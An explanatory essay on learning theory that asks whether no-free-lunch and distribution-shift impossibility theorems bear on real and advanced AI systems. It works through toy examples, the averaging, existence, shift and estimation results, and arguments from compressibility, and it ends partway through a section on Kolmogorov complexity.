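# Do worst-case impossibility theorems about distribution shift matter for real and advanced AI systems?

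## What distribution shift is and what the dispute is about

A machine-learning model learns a rule from examples drawn from a *training distribution* and, once in use, applies that rule to new inputs drawn from a *test distribution*. Most classical learning theory assumes that the two distributions are the same. *Distribution shift* is any difference between them. When they differ, inputs from the test distribution and the model's performance on them are called *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

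Such differences are common. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions medical systems used with patients and scanners unlike those in the training data, vehicles driven in weather and traffic that no finite training set could cover, and language models asked about events missing from their training text. A *domain* is one source of data, such as one hospital, one camera or one range of input lengths. *Domain generalization* is learning from some domains to do well on another for which no data were available.

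Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the price of a shift as an extra term. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the test distribution, and $R(f)$ the average error of a model $f$. Then

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f).$$

*Standard training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes average error on the training data. This aims to reduce the first term, and classical theory explains when low error on a sample from $P$ implies low error on $P$ as a whole. Neither constrains the second term, which may be zero, large, or, if the new inputs are easier, negative.

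How badly a model can perform under distribution shift depends a good deal on the *support* of the training distribution, roughly the set of inputs it can produce. Suppose that 10% of the patients in one hospital's training data are over eighty, compared with 40% of the patients at a second hospital. Both age groups lie inside the training support. If the relation between scan and diagnosis is the same at both hospitals, and the patients don't differ in any other way, an engineer can estimate the model's error at the second hospital from the first hospital's data by counting each patient over eighty four times and each younger patient two-thirds of a time. This method can't estimate the error on a kind of patient the first hospital never saw, because its data contain no such patients to reweight.

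This picture is less clear for a *pretrained model*, which its developer first trains on a very broad body of data and then adapts to a task or simply prompts. Zhao models the broad body as a weighted mixture of many sources. Wang and colleagues object to speaking of one training distribution at all, because a modern language model is trained in several stages (general text, then instructions with answers, then preference data) and an input can be familiar from one stage and foreign to another. In their example, a model that has seen plenty of the relevant code in pretraining may still mishandle a programming request in an unusual format, because it fails to follow the instructions rather than because it lacks knowledge. Developers also often don't release the pretraining data, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a given input lies inside the support.

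### The red pixel

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give a simple example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A network learns to label photos as cat or dog, and it rarely makes a mistake on the training distribution. The top-left pixel of every training photo happens to be red. Then someone shows the network a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow.

The network might have learned to tell cats from dogs, as intended. It might instead have learned a rule that gives the same answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended rule is $x$, and the other is $x \oplus y$, the "exclusive or", which equals 1 when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1.

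| Photo | Top-left pixel | Occurs in training? | "Cat or dog" | "Cat or dog, reversed if the pixel is not red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red | Yes | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | Never | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | Never | Dog | Cat |

Every further photo of the same kind falls in one of the top two rows, where the two rules agree, so a million photos can't distinguish between them any better than ten. Each photo multiplies the credence in both rules by the same factor, so the ratio between the two credences stays the same. One labelled photo with a yellow pixel would decide between the rules, but no such photo can come from the training distribution. The training data also allow two other rules, one that answers "cat" to everything yellow and one that answers "dog", which makes four ways to fill in the bottom two rows.

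In Zhao's equation, both rules have $R_P = 0$. If every test photo has a yellow pixel, $\Delta$ is 0 for the first rule and 1, its maximum, for the second.

Nobody seriously expects a working image classifier to fail like this, including Aaronson and colleagues. They chose this trivial case because everyone predicts success and classical learning theory cannot explain it. The training data alone cannot determine which rule the learner adopts, so the choice must also depend on its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. The network's architecture and how its developers train it both contribute to this bias.

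Whether "cat or dog" is the simpler rule depends on the vocabulary used to write the rules, a difficulty philosophers know from Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle of 1946. Aaronson and colleagues note that one could set up a learner for which the reversed rule is natural and the plain rule complicated. Shown the same red-pixel photos, that learner would output the reversed rule. They add that the two rules are nearly equally easy to represent in a neural network. So even with the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the list of candidate rules fixed, the outcome on yellow photos depends on the learner's defaults.

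Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this kind of default a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can express a very wide range of rules but is biased towards the simpler ones among those that fit. A soft bias helps when there is evidence, because the evidence can override it. There is no evidence about yellow photos, so the bias alone determines how the model handles them.

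Unlike a pixel that never varies in training, the feature that causes trouble more often does vary but happens to correlate with the label. A *spurious feature* is one that predicts the label in training but need not do so elsewhere. In a toy model of Zhao's, one "core" feature determines the label in every domain, while a second feature agrees with the label with a probability that differs from domain to domain. If that probability is high in all the training domains, standard training may well produce a model that relies on the second feature, since it can be easier to exploit. Training domains in which the probability varies would show that the second feature is unreliable, but the learner's ability has no effect on whether such domains were collected.

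### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument about distribution shift comes from people answering different questions. The first is the mathematical question of whether a guarantee exists. In this literature, that usually means a *worst-case guarantee*, which holds for every target rule and every shift in a stated set. The second is the empirical question of whether a particular model will do well on a particular test distribution. The third is whether anyone can know this before labelled examples from the test distribution are available.

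For the red pixel, the answers differ. There is no guarantee as long as the stated set contains both rules, but an ordinary classifier will almost certainly do fine. Most engineers would predict this beforehand, but from their experience with other classifiers, since the training photos provide no evidence about it.

Knowing in advance is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it looks like a by-product of the other two. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) studies it on its own. An engineer has a trained classifier, labelled data from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution, and wants to know how accurate the classifier will be on those inputs. The paper proves that, without assumptions about the shift, this is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new distribution.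 Even complete knowledge of the training distribution and of the new inputs would not be enough to determine the accuracy.

Garg and colleagues show why with an example in which the engineer knows that one of two shifts has happened. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the relation from input to label stays the same. Under *label shift*, the mix of labels changes but the inputs that go with each label look as before. In an epidemic, for instance, more patients are ill, but the ill ones have the usual symptoms. In the example, the same training distribution and the same new inputs are consistent with both shifts, yet every classifier has a different error rate under each. A method that estimates the error correctly for covariate shift must therefore get it wrong for label shift.

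The same paper then offers a method that works rather well, called Average Thresholded Confidence. Using held-out training data, the engineer picks a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier errs on 8% of the held-out data, 8% of those inputs fall below the threshold. The engineer then applies the same threshold to the new inputs, and if 20% fall below it, the predicted accuracy is 80%. Garg and colleagues report estimates two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods across digitally corrupted photos, re-collected versions of standard datasets, new subpopulations and shifts from real deployments.

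The proof and the method are compatible, because the method must fail on some shifts, as stated in its own paper. In the pixel example, a network that had learned the reversed rule might be just as confident about yellow photos as about red ones. The method would then predict near-perfect accuracy for a classifier that was wrong every time.

Knowing in advance also differs from detecting at the moment of use that an input is unfamiliar. Zhao gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. It makes no mistakes on those images, but it is useless to the clinic that bought the scanner. A model can also stay confident through a subtle shift and be wrong.

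### Two views of the impossibility theorems

Several theorems show that no learner is guaranteed to do well on every problem, or on test data with no assumed relation to its training data. One camp regards these theorems as *vacuous* in practice, meaning that they are true but only about cases that do not arise.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make the most developed case for this view in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They respond to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which state that no learner does well on all problems, or that all learners do equally well averaged over all problems. They point out that such an average is almost entirely over problems with effectively random labels, where there is nothing to learn. Real datasets have structure, much of it shared by fields that look unrelated, and neural networks are biased towards that kind of structure. They write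 that this shared structure "nullifies the limitations imposed by no free lunch theorems".

*No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, a page on the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes the point more bluntly. It argues that for every universe in which an action gains you five dollars, there is another in which it loses you five, but people happen to live in an orderly universe and can act accordingly. It adds that human intelligence works, so a theorem that ruled out machine intelligence in general would be wrong about the brain as well. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, a forum post, applies this to advanced AI, arguing that making plans that succeed in the real world, or inventing a technology, has little in common with guessing a function generated by coin flips.

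The strongest version of this view rests on the regularity of the world, not on luck, and that regularity is about as well supported as anything people believe. For example, changing the colour of a corner pixel does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Engineers learn nothing by restating this assumption before every deployment. On this view, they would do better to measure how models behave under the shifts that do occur.

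Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their argument as it applies to distribution shift. The argument concerns learning problems on which a learner generalizes poorly, which they distinguish from out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs on which a trained model fails. Extending it to shift requires a further premise, that the differences between training and test distributions are also regular in ways that suit the model's bias. This may often be true, but it does not follow from the compressibility of datasets.

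The other camp holds that good performance on one distribution supports a prediction about another only when combined with an assumption about how the two are related, and that the theorems prove such an assumption indispensable. Nobody in this camp concludes that learning is hopeless. Aaronson and colleagues start from the need for an assumption and propose one, that the true rule and the learned rule depend on few features and that the two distributions overlap on those features. Zhao argues that low error in training does not always imply low error on a new distribution, and that the theory's job is to make the assumptions explicit. Garg and colleagues make much the same point about methods for predicting accuracy, whose success depends on assumptions that may go unstated.

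This view is strongest when there is no past experience to rely on. In the pixel example, everybody knows the premise and has excellent reason to hold it. When an AI system faces a situation unlike anything in its training, its developers may have no comparable experience to support the premise, but they still rely on it even if they don't write it down.

The two sides agree on the mathematics. Goldblum and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem themselves, and Arbital states that such theorems hold across universes in general and that some results of this kind, such as the second law of thermodynamics, also apply in ours. The disagreement is about which target rules and shifts a guarantee should cover, and what evidence justifies leaving out the others. Zhao explains that if the set of possible test distributions is too large, it includes ones with arbitrary labels, and no model can do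 well on all of them, but if it is too narrow, it may leave out the shift that matters in deployment.

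## What the impossibility theorems prove

Both camps accept the mathematics, but people often cite "the no-free-lunch theorem" as if it were one result. The argument relies mostly on four results with different assumptions. The averaging theorem and the existence theorem assume no distribution shift, meaning that training and test inputs come from the same source and the same rule labels both. Only the shift theorem and the estimation result allow the test distribution to differ from the training distribution. Showing that the averaging theorem has no practical bearing therefore doesn't establish anything about shift.

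### The averaging theorem

Suppose a learner has seen the labels of all inputs except two, $a$ and $b$, and every label is either 0 or 1. The two missing labels have four possible combinations. For each one, the table shows how many labels the learner gets right if it guesses 0 for both inputs, and how many if it guesses 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$.

| True labels of $a$ and $b$ | Correct answers if the guess is 0, 0 | Correct answers if the guess is 0, 1 |
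|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each guess averages one correct answer out of two, and so do the two guesses not shown. How the learner arrived at its guess doesn't change this average, because all four rows are consistent with everything it has seen.

The same holds for any number of unseen inputs. Pick one of them and pair off the labelings that differ only there. Both members of a pair produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction for both and is right about exactly one. Across all labelings it is right about that input half the time, and the argument works equally well for every other unseen input. With $n$ unseen inputs, let $\mathrm{err}_A(f)$ be the share of them that learner $A$ gets wrong when the target rule is $f$. Then

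$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_f \mathrm{err}_A(f) = \frac{1}{2},$$

where the sum runs over the $2^n$ target rules that fit the training data.

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, describes this as a balance in which a learner that does better than chance in some situations must do worse than chance, to the same degree, in others. In the first column of the table, the scores relative to chance are +1, 0, 0 and −1. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, shows that, loosely speaking, "as many" targets favour learner $A$ over learner $B$ as favour $B$ over $A$. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* gives the conditions of Wolpert's result: labels without noise, a score that counts wrong answers, and a test on inputs outside the training set. The last condition is needed because, on inputs it has already seen, a learner that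 remembers their labels beats one that does not.

One of Wolpert's examples is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the training data and choosing whichever learning method does best on it. "Anti-cross-validation" chooses the method that does worst. Averaged over all targets, the two are equally good on unseen inputs. This follows from the pairing argument. If every labeling counts equally, the held-back labels carry no information about the labels of unseen inputs, so a method's accuracy on the held-back data doesn't predict its accuracy on unseen inputs.

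Wolpert also concludes that when a learner chooses from a small class of rules and the chosen rule fits a large training set well, one still cannot say that it will probably do well on unseen inputs. This seems to contradict classical learning theory, but the two are compatible because the classical theorems bound the chance that a bad rule fits the training data by accident. Suppose ten candidate rules are tested on 100 different training inputs whose labels come from coin flips. The chance that any of the ten rules fits all 100 labels is at most $10/2^{100}$, so misleading fits are extremely rare, as the classical theorems require. But if such a fit did occur, the rule would still be right on only half of the remaining inputs, on average. To conclude that a particular fit is probably not misleading, one also needs to know how common genuine fits are, which depends on which targets are likely.

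Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that the theorems matter because of what they imply for non-uniform distributions over problems. This is a reply to the objection that nobody thinks all labelings are equally likely. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, adds that there are, loosely speaking, "as many priors" on which one learner beats another as the reverse. (A prior assigns a probability to each possible labeling.) A short argument for a fixed training set gives the idea. Take any prior under which $A$ has a lower expected error than $B$ on the unseen inputs. Now move the probability of each labeling to the labeling with every unseen label flipped. Every right answer becomes wrong and vice versa, so an expected error of $e$ becomes $1-e$, and $B$ now has the lower expected error.

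The argument is valid, but the mirror image of a sensible prior need not be sensible. Someone who is confident that the sun will rise tomorrow does not have to take equally seriously a prior under which it almost certainly won't. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a reply to Schaffer, makes a similar complaint about counting targets. It accepts the conservation law but argues that adding up performance over all targets, however improbable, is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Wolpert also points out that there are free-lunch theorems as well as no-free-lunch ones, so he does not claim that learners are equal in every respect.

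### The existence theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a result that doesn't average over targets. Suppose there are more than twice as many possible inputs as training examples. Then for every learner there is a distribution of inputs, and a target rule that labels them without error, such that the learner has an error rate of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the random draw of training examples. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalized the theorem so that a computer can check the proof.

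The lecture notes *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024) give a short version of the proof. It takes $2m$ equally likely inputs and labels each by a coin flip. The learner sees $m$ examples, which cover at most half of the inputs. A random test input is therefore new to it with probability at least 1/2, and on a new input it is wrong half the time. Its expected error, averaged over the coin flips, is at least 1/4, so at least one labeling must give an expected error of 1/4 or more. That labeling is the bad target.

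The last step turns an expected error into a probability. Let $p$ be the probability that the error is at least 1/8 on the bad target. In those cases the error is at most 1, and in all others it is below 1/8, so

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \le p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{8}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \ge \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

When $m = 1$, the whole construction fits in a table. There are two equally likely inputs, $a$ and $b$, and the learner sees the label of one. The table gives the expected error rate over both inputs for three learners. The first gives the unseen input the same label as the seen one, the second gives it the opposite label, and the third always guesses 0.

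| Target (labels of $a$ and $b$) | Same label | Opposite label | Always guess 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each learner has its own bad target, which another learner can find easy. The figures 1/8 and 1/7 are also conservative. With 100 draws from 200 equally likely inputs, some inputs come up more than once, so on average about 61% stay unseen and the average error is about 30%. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include an exercise in which there are at least $k$ times as many inputs as training examples. The expected error on the bad target is then at least $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2k}$, or 45% for $k = 10$, which is close to guessing.

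The bad target is chosen after the learner and the number of examples, and Sutherland stresses that it depends on both. A target that is bad for a learner at one number of examples may therefore not be bad at a larger number. A learner that memorizes, for instance, will eventually have seen all 200 inputs, and a new bad target then needs a larger set of inputs. A target that is bad for one learner may also be easy for another. Suppose a second learner is given a list of 1,000 rules that includes the target, and picks any rule on the list that fits its examples. A rule with an error rate above 1/8 fits $m$ random examples with probability below $(7/8)^m$, so the chance that at least one such rule on the list fits them all is below $1000 \cdot (7/8)^m$. At 67 examples this is less than 1/7, however many inputs there are. The existence theorem also applies to this second learner, but its bad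 target has to be a rule that isn't on the list.

Prior knowledge about the target rule helps only if it excludes enough possible labelings. A class of rules *shatters* a set of inputs if it contains a rule for every possible labeling of that set, and the *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Rules of the form "1 below some cutoff, 0 above it" have VC dimension 1, since no such rule can give 0 to the smaller of two numbers and 1 to the larger. Intervals on a line have dimension 2, and upright rectangles in a plane have dimension 4. The existence theorem holds for any class with a VC dimension of at least $2m$, even if the learner knows that the target belongs to it, because the class contains a rule for every outcome of the coin flips and so knowing the class doesn't help the learner predict the labels of the unseen half.

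More data weakens the worst case, as long as the test inputs come from the training distribution. Sutherland proves that for a class of VC dimension $d$ and a sample of $m > d/2$ examples, every learner has some target on which its error exceeds $(d-1)/(32m)$ with probability above 1/100. If $d$ is 1,001 and $m$ is 100,000, this bound is about 0.03%.

A class with a small VC dimension can still be the wrong class, though. Sutherland points out that reversing every rule's answer on a fixed set of inputs produces a new class with exactly the same VC dimension. The rule "cat or dog" and its pixel-dependent rival from the red-pixel example could therefore belong to two different classes with the same VC dimension. The learner needs a class that has a small VC dimension and also contains the target, or something close to it, and the theory provides no method for finding one.

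### The shift theorem

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the target is one of three rules: "always 0", "1 on even numbers and 0 on odd numbers", or "1 on odd numbers and 0 on even numbers". The training data consist of $M$ odd numbers, all labeled 0. These data rule out the third rule, but the first two both give 0 on every odd number, so more odd examples cannot rule out either of them. Whatever the learner answers for the number 2, it is wrong under one of the two remaining rules.

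Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove that almost every class of rules has this weakness. For any countably infinite set of inputs, any class of more than two rules, and any number $M$, there is a way to split the inputs into $M$ training inputs and the rest so that no learner recovers every target in the class. This holds even if the learner knows the class and all its training labels are correct.

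Given any three rules from the class, at least two agree at each input, because every rule outputs 0 or 1. Each input therefore belongs to the *agreement set* of at least one pair, the set of inputs on which that pair agrees. There are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs, so at least one pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. Suppose the $M$ training inputs all come from that pair's agreement set. The training data are then identical whichever of the two rules is the target, so the learner returns the same answer in both cases. Since the two rules are different, that answer can equal at most one of them.

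In the example, "always 0" and "1 on even numbers" agree on the odd numbers, "always 0" and "1 on odd numbers" agree on the even numbers, and the two parity rules agree nowhere. The theorem applies only once "always 0" is included, because if the parity rules were the only candidates, a single label would identify the correct one. According to Yang and colleagues, the theorem does not apply to a class of two rules exactly when the rules agree on only finitely many inputs.

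This result is much harsher than the existence theorem, even though it concerns a much smaller class. The three rules have VC dimension 1, and without a shift, two dozen random examples would be plenty to get the error below 1/8 most of the time. The order of choices is also harsher, because the shift theorem fixes one split before the learner is chosen, and every learner fails on that split for some target. That target can still vary from learner to learner, as it does in the existence theorem.

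Each of the three target rules can be written in a few words, so the usual objection to no-free-lunch theorems, that they depend on targets without structure, does not apply to this one. A critic has to object to the split instead, by arguing that nobody would train a model only on odd numbers and then use it on even ones. Yang and colleagues show that limits on complexity do not remove the problem in general. Their result covers any countably infinite class of rules and any complexity measure that puts only finitely many rules below each level. If the inputs are revealed in a fixed order, some finite number of them is enough to distinguish all rules up to a given level of complexity. But for any growth rate chosen in advance, there is an order that makes the number of inputs needed grow faster than that rate as the level rises.

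This doesn't imply that a learner will get the even numbers wrong. A learner with a simplicity bias might choose "always 0", and it would be right if that were the target. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a learner is right but can't confirm it. The class contains "always 0" and every rule that answers 1 on a single number and 0 everywhere else. If the target is "always 0", a learner that tries that rule first is right immediately and never changes its answer. But after any finite number of zeros, infinitely many other rules still fit, because the single 1 could be at any number the learner hasn't seen. The learner succeeds only because of the order in which it tries the rules.

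### What survives when the conditions are weaker

Yang and colleagues also give a version of the shift theorem for a learner that only needs a low error rate under some test distribution, which is much less demanding than recovering a rule exactly on infinitely many inputs. Suppose half of the test inputs are even. On each even number, the learner's answer is wrong under either "always 0" or "1 on even numbers", so its error rates under the two rules add up to at least 1/2, and one of them is at least 1/4. The general version requires a test distribution that gives every input nonzero probability. Then, for some fixed error level above zero, no number of training inputs is enough to keep the error below that level under every split.

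So the impossibility result still holds, but the size of the error now depends on how often the test distribution includes the disputed inputs. If only one test input in a thousand is even, the same argument guarantees an error of only 0.05%. Whether that is negligible depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

If the inputs are revealed in a fixed order and every input comes up eventually, any learner that fits its data will reach an error rate close to zero. It can only be wrong on inputs not yet revealed, and their share of the test distribution shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is weak, since a lookup table also meets it. A fixed order also helps a learner identify the rule exactly. With the numbers in their usual order, the labels of 1 and 2 are enough to tell the three rules apart. For any finite class of rules, there is a point by which a single learner can identify the target,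 whichever rule it is. If the class is infinite but can be listed, a learner can still identify each target eventually, but no single point is late enough for all of them. Guarantees about training on short inputs and testing on longer ones are of this kind, and hold only when inputs are revealed in order of length.

Random sampling changes the result more. Yang and colleagues prove that if the class is finite and the training distribution gives every input some probability, however small, a large enough sample suffices to learn any target in the class, whatever the test distribution. In the example, suppose 1% of training inputs are even. A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one even number, whose label shows whether the target is "1 on even numbers". The learner would then make no mistakes even if the share of even numbers rose from 1% in training to 100% in testing.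 The required sample size depends on how rare the rarest informative inputs are. If one training input in a million is even, the learner needs about three million examples for the same 95% chance.

The failure returns if the training distribution gives even numbers zero probability. However many odd numbers the learner sees from an infinite supply, for some target its error still exceeds a fixed level with probability at least 1/2. Yang and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the training support includes the inputs on which the candidate rules differ, not on the number of different training inputs.

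One guarantee does hold for every order of inputs, but it limits only the number of mistakes, not their timing. If someone reveals the correct label after each prediction, a learner with the three rules can answer 0 until it first sees a 1, which identifies the target. It makes at most one mistake, whatever the order. Yang and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Littlestone that identifies the classes for which such a bound exists. They also note two limits. The order of inputs can postpone the mistake indefinitely, so a long run without errors does not show that the learner has found the rule. And if the labels arrive only at the end of a batch, the bound counts all the errors in that batch as one mistake. If a million even numbers come in before anyone reveals a label, all million answers can be wrong.

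### The estimation result

The impossibility result of Garg and colleagues concerns the more modest aim of knowing a model's accuracy in advance. Suppose a clinic has training data on 1,000 patients, in which 180 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones have a cough. The classifier calls everyone with a cough ill and everyone else healthy, so it is wrong about 100 patients, or 10%. Later, 1,000 new patients arrive without diagnoses, and 580 of them have a cough.

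Label shift, as in an epidemic, could explain this. If 600 of the new patients are ill, and coughs are as common as before among both the ill and the healthy, then 540 ill patients and 40 healthy ones have a cough, 580 in total. The classifier misses 60 ill patients and raises 40 false alarms, so its error rate is still 10%. Under covariate shift, a patient with a cough is as likely to be ill as before. In training, 80 of the 260 patients with a cough were healthy, so about 178 of the new 580 would be healthy. Of the 740 without a cough, 20 were ill, so about 11 of the new 420 would be ill. The classifier would misdiagnose both groups, for an error rate of about 19%. Both explanations fit the training data and the new inputs perfectly, so no calculation from these data can show whether the error rate is 10% or 19%.

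Garg and colleagues prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is determined if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels. If one relation is left, any classifier's error can be calculated from it. If two are left, they assign different label probabilities to some inputs. A classifier that answers each of these inputs with a label that is less likely under the first relation than under the second has a higher error under the first. The available data would be the same under both relations, however much there was, so they can't determine which error is correct. With no assumptions, the true labels could match the classifier's answers everywhere or nowhere, so its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

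Garg and colleagues say that in their own example, which uses bell curves instead of coughs, the two shifts give different errors for every classifier. That is slightly too strong, because the last step of their derivation has a sign error. A particular classifier can have a predictable accuracy even when the type of shift is unknown. For example, if the clinic's training data had contained as many ill patients as healthy ones, with the same symptoms, the cough rule would have been wrong 10% of the time under both explanations. The impossibility result still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

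An assumption such as covariate shift makes the estimate possible again, but only for inputs inside the training support. Garg and colleagues also cite a related 2010 result by Ben-David and colleagues that, without further assumptions, labeled training data and unlabeled test inputs are not enough to find the best classifier for the test distribution.

### How often the bad case occurs

The 1/7 in the existence theorem is the probability of a harmful training sample given that the target is already the bad one. The overall failure rate also depends on how often such targets occur, which the theorem does not give. The probability of 1/2 in the sampling version of the shift theorem has the same limitation.

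This gap matters for a 2024 argument by van Rooij and colleagues that a theorem of theirs refutes claims that human-level AI is inevitable in the foreseeable future. Given a standard conjecture about computation, the theorem implies that no efficient learning algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing on every learnable task of a certain broad kind. Sutherland replies that this only establishes that each algorithm has some hard tasks. A task on which the right response is always "banana please" is plainly not one of them, and the theorem does not settle whether human-like behaviour is.

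The table shows the order of the choices in each of the four results. Each choice may depend on all the choices to its left.

| Result | Is there a shift? | Order of the choices | Conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging theorem | No | For every learner, averaged over all targets | Half the answers on unseen inputs are wrong | How likely each target is |
| Existence theorem | No | For every training size below half the number of inputs, for every learner, for some target | Error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 | How often a learner meets its bad targets |
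| Shift theorem | Yes | For every class of more than two rules on infinitely many inputs, for every training size, for some split, for every learner, for some target | The learner does not recover the target | How often real training data omit the inputs on which plausible rules differ, and which rule the learner will pick when they do |
| Estimation result | Yes | For every estimation method, for some shift and some classifier | The estimate is wrong, even with unlimited data | How often such shifts occur, and whether the classifier in use is affected |

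## Whether real problems resemble an average over all possible ones

The averaging theorem gives equal weight to every way of labeling the unseen inputs. Critics object that almost all of these labelings have no pattern, so the average has little to do with the problems people want to solve. Their objection is partly philosophical, because they deny that equal weighting is a neutral starting point, and partly empirical, because it depends on what real data and neural networks are like.

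### What equal weighting assumes

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with someone who predicts each morning whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. Over three mornings, there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

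Giving every history equal weight rules out learning from experience, which ignorance alone does not require. After two tasty mornings, the only histories left are TTT and TTN, which still have equal weight, so the probability of a third tasty morning is still 1/2. The same would be true of the next morning after a thousand tasty ones. Someone just as ignorant could instead spread their belief evenly over the *number* of tasty mornings. Zero, one, two and three would each get 1/4, divided equally among the histories with that number. TTT then gets 1/4 and TTN gets 1/12, so two tasty mornings raise the probability of a third from 1/2 to 3/4.

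George Boole made this observation in 1854, pointing out that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, earlier draws have no bearing on later ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who considers equal weighting for endless sequences. Equal weighting then requires very strong beliefs, because anyone who adopts it must be certain that breakfast will be tasty on half of all mornings in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

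Wolpert wrote that some algorithms do better than others in practice because real problems are not uniformly distributed. But pure reasoning can't rule out a patternless world, so in his view anyone who uses a learning method has to justify believing in a more orderly one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this shows only that all learners *might* be equal, as far as pure reasoning goes. To conclude that they *are* equal, Wolpert has to assume that problems are uniformly distributed, and they say he has given no good reason for that. They also doubt that it makes sense to talk about the physical chance of a learning problem.

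Without the uniform distribution, something like the existence theorem still holds, which says that every learner that works from data alone fails on some problem that another could solve. Every such learner therefore needs an inductive bias, but learners need not be equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Belot (2021) on predicting endless sequences. In these results, for every learner there is another learner that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too, so some learners are strictly better than others, although none is best.

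Many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a class of candidate rules, or model, chosen by the user. Learning theory can show that minimizing training error is a better way to choose from that class than maximizing it, and that cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation, but it can't show that the user picked a good class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a learning method is always justified relative to such a model. To defend a prediction, a user therefore has to defend the model for the case at hand, which is a much smaller task than proving that the universe is regular.

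A formula of Wolpert's helps to locate what is left of the disagreement. It expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry per target rule. In simplified form,

$$\text{expected accuracy of } A = \sum_f P(f)\cdot \mathrm{acc}_A(f),$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability of target $f$ and $\mathrm{acc}_A(f)$ is the accuracy of learner $A$ on it. If all the $P(f)$ are equal, the sum over unseen inputs is 1/2 for every learner. A learner beats chance when its high accuracies fall on the probable targets. Whether they do is an empirical question.

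### Real labels can be compressed

Goldblum and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity to study both lists. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs it. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, but a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than itself, because short programs are scarce. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ programs of at most $k$ bits, so fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

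For learning, the complexity of the labels matters more than that of the inputs, since highly regular photos could still have coin-flip labels. Goldblum and colleagues therefore use trained classifiers to compress labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs and the same classifier, and the sender wants to transmit the correct labels. A standard code spends about $-\log_2 p$ bits on a label to which the classifier gave probability $p$, so a label it thought likely is cheap and a surprising one is expensive. If the receiver doesn't have the classifier yet, the sender must transmit that as well. For $n$ labels $Y$ and inputs $X$, this gives

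$$\frac{K(Y\mid X)}{n} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{CE}}{\ln 2} + \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + c}{n}.$$

Here $K(Y\mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels given the inputs, $\mathrm{CE}$ is the classifier's loss (the average of $-\ln p$ over the correct labels), $K(p)$ is the complexity of the classifier, and $c$ is a small constant.

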